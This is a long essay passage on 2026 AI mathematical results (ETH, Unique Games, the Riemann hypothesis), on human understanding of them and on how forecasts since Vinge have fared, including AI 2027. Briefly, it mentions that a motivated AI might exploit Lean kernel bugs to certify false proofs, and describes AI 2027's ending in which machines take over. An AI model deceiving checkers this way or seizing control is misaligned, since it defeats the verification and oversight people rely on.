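Szeider did the first of these jobs for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In the note where he calculated when the algorithm would begin to help, he confirmed that OpenAI's Lean statement correctly expressed the intended result, though with a slightly weaker bound than the paper's. Neal McBurnett downloaded all the formal proofs in OpenAI's October release and ran his own checks on them. He wrote in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) that the proofs were internally consistent, "not that I understood any of them".

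The kernel matters most if the mind writing the proof wants to deceive. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalled that past bugs in Lean had allowed proofs that 0 equals 1. He thought a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such bugs to prove a false statement, but he saw no sign that one was doing so. Nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed. Lean therefore greatly reduces how much a person has to understand, but she still has to trust that people programmed it correctly.

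### What mathematicians could follow

Two days after OpenAI announced its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) linked to follow-up proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, who gave up some of the algorithm's speed to simplify the argument. Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's paper to anyone who wanted to understand the proof. He had not verified the result himself, but considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. Another researcher, Bernardo Subercaseaux, had already noticed that the result also gives a slightly faster way to simulate an imaginary computer that always guesses right.

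Human understanding of the original papers was less complete. The archive page for Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), classifies the text as mainly AI-generated and gives the level of human understanding as "some parts". But the ideas spread quickly. By 21 November, Siggy, a blogger with a doctorate in physics, was explaining them to general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026). A week later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had produced a self-contained proof of only 18 pages.

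Researchers failed to find a refutation in the 27 years after Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the hypothesis, yet some simplified one within two days of seeing it. This is strong evidence that an idea can be very hard for humans to find but much easier to understand. It doesn't show what humans could have done without AI, however. Mazor and Pass wrote that the main ideas behind their constructions were their own, but they had used OpenAI's model Astra extensively to learn about the problem, explore possible constructions and turn sketches into proofs.

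The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was much harder to read. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for many years, looked at it on the night of its release and sent her impressions to her husband, Aaronson, who published them in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). Proofs in this field often use codes that write out a short message at great length so that a checker can test it by reading only a few places. This proof used a completely new code instead of the long code or the short code, which Moshkovitz might have expected. She said the new code had a "crazy recursive construction", which she also called "alien craziness".

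Her second complaint was that the paper was too badly written for anyone to read without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work could be used despite known impossibility results, and many of the citations were irrelevant. To find out what one central component did, she asked Astra, which pieced together an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper.

The strange code is the only evidence that a machine's ideas might be hard for people to grasp, since human authors also write confusing papers. An idea counts as incomprehensible only if people cannot understand it after a patient explanation, which nobody had given Moshkovitz. She still identified what was new within hours. She also thought there might be another proof based on a more natural code, and that there was a lot to learn "from the aliens". But the day after the release, Aaronson wrote that humans seemed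 to understand almost none of the new proofs yet.

The AI was not far ahead of human researchers in this area. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rushed to publish an important result when they heard rumors of the AI proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the number of primes up to n stays extremely close to a simple estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The release consisted of a four-page note and Lean source code, without a paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

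The proof's code has 17.4 million lines. Reading it at one line a second would take 201 days without sleep, and thinking about each line for a minute would take about 145 years of full-time work. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organizations behind Lean and its main mathematical library declared full confidence in the proof the day after its release. Yet McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

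The length is weaker evidence of difficult ideas than it seems. Alpöge first said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and that the true figure was 60,000. He had made the Lean version long partly for amusement and expected most of it to prove unnecessary. Another mathematician, who had worked on the problem for more than a decade, then released his own proof of fewer than 1,000 pages. If it is correct, people already have a proof they can read in a few months.

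The neuroscientist Tony Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's search through chess positions. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, he writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can currently tell. Zador is not a mathematician, and nobody has read the whole proof, so this judgement is provisional. If he is right, the proof is hard for people because it is long, and it doesn't support the idea that there are concepts humans cannot understand.

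The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede deny that the Lean code counts as a proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. They are right that the code gave mathematicians almost no insight when it appeared. But whether or not we call the code a proof, mathematicians learned that the Riemann hypothesis is true before they understood why, and they can now use it to prove other theorems.

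McBurnett quotes Terence Tao's suggestion that mathematicians give less credit for proving something first and more for what he calls proof digestion. This includes explaining results and finding each one's "right proof rather than its first proof". Aaronson expected mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas behind the Riemann proof, and wondered how many more such results would appear in the meantime.

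In October, OpenAI released 372 groups of results at once. If 50 teams each needed three months to digest one group, they would need almost two years to get through them all. If a similar batch arrived every year, the teams would fall further behind, even if they could understand any result they chose to study. This supports reading Vinge's "unknowable" as "too fast to follow", but not as "incomprehensible".

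### How far the evidence reaches

The AI systems of 2026 are better than human experts at finding many proofs, but their work was easier to understand than a much greater mind's might be, partly because they learned mathematics largely from human writing. People had also posed most of the famous problems the systems solved, so they knew what an answer would mean before the systems found it. A mind far beyond ours might work on questions that nobody has thought to ask.

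Mathematical work can also be checked unusually well, because a program such as Lean can confirm that a proof is correct. There is no such check on whether a plan for running a country will turn out well, so someone who cannot follow a superhuman mind's reasons for such a plan could look at how the mind's earlier plans turned out, if there were any, or wait to see what happens.

Mathematicians who had not understood the Riemann proof by early December had been trying for only about two weeks, so their failure is hardly evidence of a permanent limit. Their success with the Exponential Time Hypothesis is better evidence, but it only concerns minds slightly ahead of ours in one subject, and it doesn't show that we could follow minds much further ahead.

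She might get there through the years in between, and Moshkovitz's use of Astra suggests how people could do something similar. A machine a little beyond us could explain the work of one further ahead, and a chain of such machines might explain ideas that no human could have understood directly. But each explanation can contain mistakes or leave out something important. In mathematics, people can ask for the explanation in Lean and have the kernel check it, but with a plan for a country they would have to trust the machine's explanation.

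## How forecasts since 1993 have fared

Nobody has reached Vinge's horizon yet, so past forecasts cannot show whether people can foresee the world beyond it. They can help show whether foresight weakens as superhuman intelligence gets closer. Vinge's claim doesn't strictly require this, because he put the barrier at the arrival of that intelligence. But he expected the future to become hard to foresee because greater minds would take over the inventing, and AI companies already leave part of their research to machines. If he was right about the cause, forecasts of AI may already be getting worse.

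### Vinge's own forecasts

The table grades Vinge's main forecasts about the approach to the Singularity, as things stood in December 2026.

| Forecast | Grade | Deciding figure |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman intelligence within thirty years of March 1993 | Not borne out | None existed in March 2023 |
| Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Undecided | Four years remain |
| Machines take over higher and higher levels of work | Borne out | By April 2026, models reliably finished three-hour software tasks |
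| True technological unemployment | Not borne out so far | AI assisted with 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025 |
| The decisive step surprises its own researchers | Undecided | No such step yet, but test scores were rising by 29 points a year |
| Powerful systems come from methods that resemble biology | Borne out | 15.3 percent errors against 26.2 percent in a 2012 contest |
| Amplifying people is easier than building AI | Not borne out | AI scored 94 percent on a very hard mathematics test by September 2026 |

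The first two rows come from the same paragraph of the 1993 essay. Vinge wrote that he expected superhuman intelligence "during the next thirty years", then mentioned Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To avoid a moving deadline, he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The second range ends seven years later than the first. If a superhuman machine arrives in 2028, he will have forecast it correctly 35 years ahead, mostly by extending a trend in computer hardware.

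In 1993, the software Vinge had in mind took over routine algebra and technical drawing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, now measures the longest software tasks that models can complete at least 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. Most members of one forecasting panel expected this length to reach three hours by the end of 2026. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), it did so in April. Since then, AI has also proved theorems that defeated the best mathematicians, which is among the highest-level work people do.

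The unemployment Vinge forecast has not appeared. In 1998 he specified that he meant persistent unemployment, not jobs moving to new sectors. Todd found no large effects on employment or output by October 2026, as he and most other forecasters had expected. AI assisted with only about one work task in 18 at the end of 2025, so most work would have remained even if AI had done all of those tasks alone. The forecast could still come true before superhuman intelligence arrives, but the time left for that is shrinking.

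Vinge imagined researchers protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic", a description that no longer fits. A combined test score that METR tracks for Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The decisive model will probably have very capable predecessors. Researchers may still misjudge when it will arrive, and they have badly misjudged dates before. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

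The most impressive entry in the table is from 1998, when Vinge said that one sign of the coming Singularity would be a turn to non-deterministic, biological methods in the most powerful systems. He added that in ten or fifteen years (2008 to 2013), people might best describe those systems in animal terms. In 2012 AlexNet, an artificial neural network, won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3 percent, while the best entry built on older methods had 26.2 percent. AlexNet learned what a dog looks like by adjusting millions of connection strengths until its answers improved, rather than by following rules that people wrote. Engineers now train all the leading AI models in broadly this way, and people do describe them in animal terms, with words such as "reflexes" and "drives".

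Vinge thought people would accept animal-like unpredictability in large enough systems, even when lives depended on them, and he cited Lassie as a precedent. He was right about how engineers would build powerful systems, but we don't yet know whether those systems will lead to the Singularity, as he inferred.

Vinge was less successful in comparing the routes to superhuman intelligence, because he thought amplifying humans would be easier than building AI. Most of the gain since 1993 has come from improvements in the machines, even if, as he could argue, a person who works with an AI model is an amplified human. The 94 percent in the table, for example, is a model's score, without a human partner, on FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems with known answers.

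### Yudkowsky and Hanson

When Yudkowsky wanted to reach the Singularity as fast as possible, his target date was 2005, which he missed by at least 21 years. A target differs from a forecast because it can fail when nobody does the planned work, so the miss reflects his plans as much as his foresight. Still, 2005 was the earliest date that would not have surprised Vinge.

Hanson expected brain emulations to be the first human-level machines. He was very probably wrong, though the question isn't settled, since no machine can yet do every human job. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many, and emulating it would take more than a wiring diagram. Neural networks that aren't copies of any brain are already proving theorems and writing software.

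Hanson and Vinge both mistakenly thought that engineers would find it easier to start from the human brain, which already works, than to design a mind from nothing. This was reasonable if the alternative was to understand intelligence well enough to program it. Training turned out to be another option, and it doesn't require engineers to copy a mind or understand the one they produce. Vinge had anticipated this in his remarks about biological methods, but he didn't revise his ranking of the routes accordingly.

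### *AI 2027*

Some forecasters have made predictions much closer to the supposed horizon. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit directed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. It tells a detailed story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over all coding early in 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the machines take over and another in which people slow AI development in time to keep control.

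*AI 2027* narrates events after machines surpass human intelligence, which Vinge thought a realistic author could not do. It concedes that the task is impossible to do properly, and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go, with even fewer past cases to learn from. But armies still find it useful to play out wars that have not happened. When superhuman machines begin making plans in the story, *AI 2027* compares predicting those plans to a weak chess player guessing the moves of a much stronger one. It describes specific plans anyway, because readers can't examine or dispute a bare statement that the machine would find some way to win.

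This defense requires less foresight than it may seem to. The writers are like a chess player who is nearly certain who will win but not what the next move will be, and they offer the moves as examples. Finding one of the machine's plans silly therefore doesn't refute the expected result, and a vivid plan adds no evidence for it. The story can make people notice consequences that a general statement would hide, such as which government office would have to decide something in a particular month.

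Kokotajlo had some credibility as a forecaster. In 2021 he wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* compares to a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. He considered AI 2027 more speculative. It extends ordinary trends for about two years, using the same approach as the 2021 forecast, and then the intelligence explosion begins. All of its predictions scored so far come from the period before the explosion.

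### Scoring the early predictions

The scenario's writers also defended its level of detail as a forecasting method. A forecaster writes down a specific course of events, waits, measures how fast reality is moving along it, and adjusts the remaining dates. They carried out the first such check in early 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). These are some of the predictions that they and Todd compared with events:

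| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, in mid-2025 | 85 percent | 74.5 percent |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Highest yearly revenue rate of any AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

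Overall, the group estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Progress on the coding test was much slower. In the scenario, scores rose 13 points from 72 percent, but the actual gain was 2.5 points, about a fifth of the predicted pace. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions held up better, including its description of AI agents as impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. The group acknowledged that some of these predictions were easy because they were already true when it published them.

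The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. The group first averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power, then across them. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75 percent and the median is 84 percent, but 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which the group considered less informative. A published graph also contained an error, so METR's measure of task length had moved at 66 percent of the pace on the graph but 104 percent of the pace the group's model implied.

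Outsiders reached somewhat different results. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, a critic cited a score of 17 percent for how much AI was speeding up AI research. One of the scorers replied that the figure was low mostly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start, so the score understated how fast that help had grown. Todd put the pace at 70 to 90 percent by the autumn of 2026 and called the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. He also noted that 2027 was the year its writers considered most likely, not the year by which they gave the event a 50 percent chance of having happened.

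A score of 65 or 90 percent supports the scenario's account of ordinary AI progress far more strongly than its account of superhuman machines. Similarly, an analyst who correctly forecast how fast railways would spread in the 1840s would not have shown that she could foresee how armies would use them.

### The timelines move back and forth

The group's dates for later milestones moved further into the future, then became earlier again. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. About three months afterwards, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but felt "somewhat more confident"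 in them because they had improved their methods.

The largest change came less than three months later. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. In a report of 5 November, it estimated that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI itself was now responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the extra speed. The two figures combine as follows:

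1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, on this measure, AI was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given a probability below 4 percent to this much acceleration by November.

Lifland and colleagues now all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed the work. They defined this as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI, even if it could employ the best humans in the world instead. In 1998 Vinge had named a similar symptom of an approaching Singularity, that the most effective research organizations would no longer be crippled by a shortage of scientists and engineers.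 Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is close to superhuman intelligence.

Their methods gave dates for the superhuman researcher that were more than a year apart. In the runs of their main model that matched the acceleration of 1.7, the median date was February 2027. A straight-line projection of how well AI chooses research directions gave July or September 2027. Extending employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028.

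METR's estimate is also uncertain. 凤凰网 reports that the speed-up could be from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. With the same guess of 80 percent, AI would have raised the pace to between about 1.1 and 2.5 times the old one. The lower figure would hardly justify a new forecast. METR also concluded that growth in computing power didn't explain the change, but it removed the evidence for this from the public version of its report.

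Other forecasters moved in the same direction that month. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was more reserved in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under half. He thought many people were correcting an earlier failure to pay attention, and asked what they had expected a report from inside Anthropic to show.

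### A wall, ordinary error or learning?

Large revisions like these can happen without any barrier to foresight, though someone who believes in the prediction horizon might take them as a sign that it is near. In August even Kokotajlo, the boldest of his group, gave the superhuman researcher only even odds of arriving before 2029, and by November the whole group expected it in 2027. To see how a date can move this much, suppose that a milestone lies 60 points away on METR's combined score. Models would reach it in four years at 15 points a year, and in just over two at 29. A forecaster who learns that the rate has doubled should halve the wait, and her new date reflects a better understanding of the situation. Mowshowitz makes the same point about exponential growth, where a small change in the rate can move a date a long way.

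The error in years is also a poor test because it tends to shrink as an event gets closer, even if the forecaster learns nothing. Someone who expects an event 30 years from now can be 28 years too late, while someone who expects it next year can be too late by a year at most. A better test is how well people predict over a fixed period, such as the next twelve months, and whether their mistakes have a pattern they could correct.

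| Explanation | Direction of errors | Twelve-month forecasts as the event nears | After a revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | Both ways | About as accurate as before | Outcomes fall within the stated range about as often as they should |
| Slow learning | Mostly one way | Remain off in the same direction | The next revision goes the same way |
| Fast learning | One way at first, then both | Become more accurate | The next outcome is closer to the forecast |
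| A wall | No steady direction | Become less accurate, whatever the method | The next forecast is no better |

The slow learner makes a mistake that she could avoid without new information. If she expects to bring her date forward next month, she already has a reason to bring it forward today. Mowshowitz in effect accuses other forecasters of this mistake.

Most of the errors Todd collected were underestimates. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, but models scored 40 percent at the end of 2025. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23 percent for the end of 2026, and models had reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, were further off than he was. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by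 the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July.

Todd traced his mistakes to two causes. He had set his forecasts about halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, but the faster trend continued. He had also misread the scale of the tests. Going from 2 to 4 percent doubles a model's score, so a step of the same size from 10 percent takes it to about 20 percent, not 12. After he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025, his forecasts became more accurate. He is grading himself, and a year is a short trial, but he could not have diagnosed and removed these errors if a wall had blocked prediction.

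The errors go in both directions. Respondents to a public forecasting survey predicted a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified for the end of 2025, but the result was 81 percent. They also predicted only about half of the AI companies' actual revenue, according to the AI Futures Project. In 2025 the project moved its own forecast dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier, which looks like ordinary error.

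The surprise of November 2026 is harder to classify. Lifland and colleagues had become more confident in August, and within three months they saw a figure that had less than a 4 percent chance under their boldest forecast. A forecaster who tracks 25 unrelated quantities should expect about one surprise that unlikely, but this quantity was central to their model. A prediction horizon would cause misses like this, and so would ordinary overconfidence. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

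METR's figures allow a rough check on whether machine inventors are already making progress harder to foresee. If progress is running at 1.9 times its old rate, and AI accounts for 0.72 of that 1.9, then about 38 percent of current progress on the score depends on AI. Forecasters underestimated that contribution. But once METR had measured it, they could say within days what it implied for the coming year, and their methods gave dates spread over some sixteen months instead of decades. Those dates may all be wrong, since they rely on much of the same evidence.

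A long record of short-range forecasts would be better evidence than any single revision. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead forecasts made from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. These totals can't distinguish the explanations. If the share of correct forecasts fell steadily over those years, on questions of equal difficulty, that would be some evidence of a wall, and a constant or rising share would be evidence against one.

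The November forecasts will provide a better test of foresight. If forecasters revise every three months and each new result falls outside the range they gave three months before, sometimes above it and sometimes below, foresight is failing close to the event. If results start to fall inside those ranges, people were able to learn from the surprise of 2026. A deliberate slowdown would spoil the test of the dates, because Lifland and colleagues made their forecasts conditional on no slowdown, and published them partly to persuade companies to slow down.
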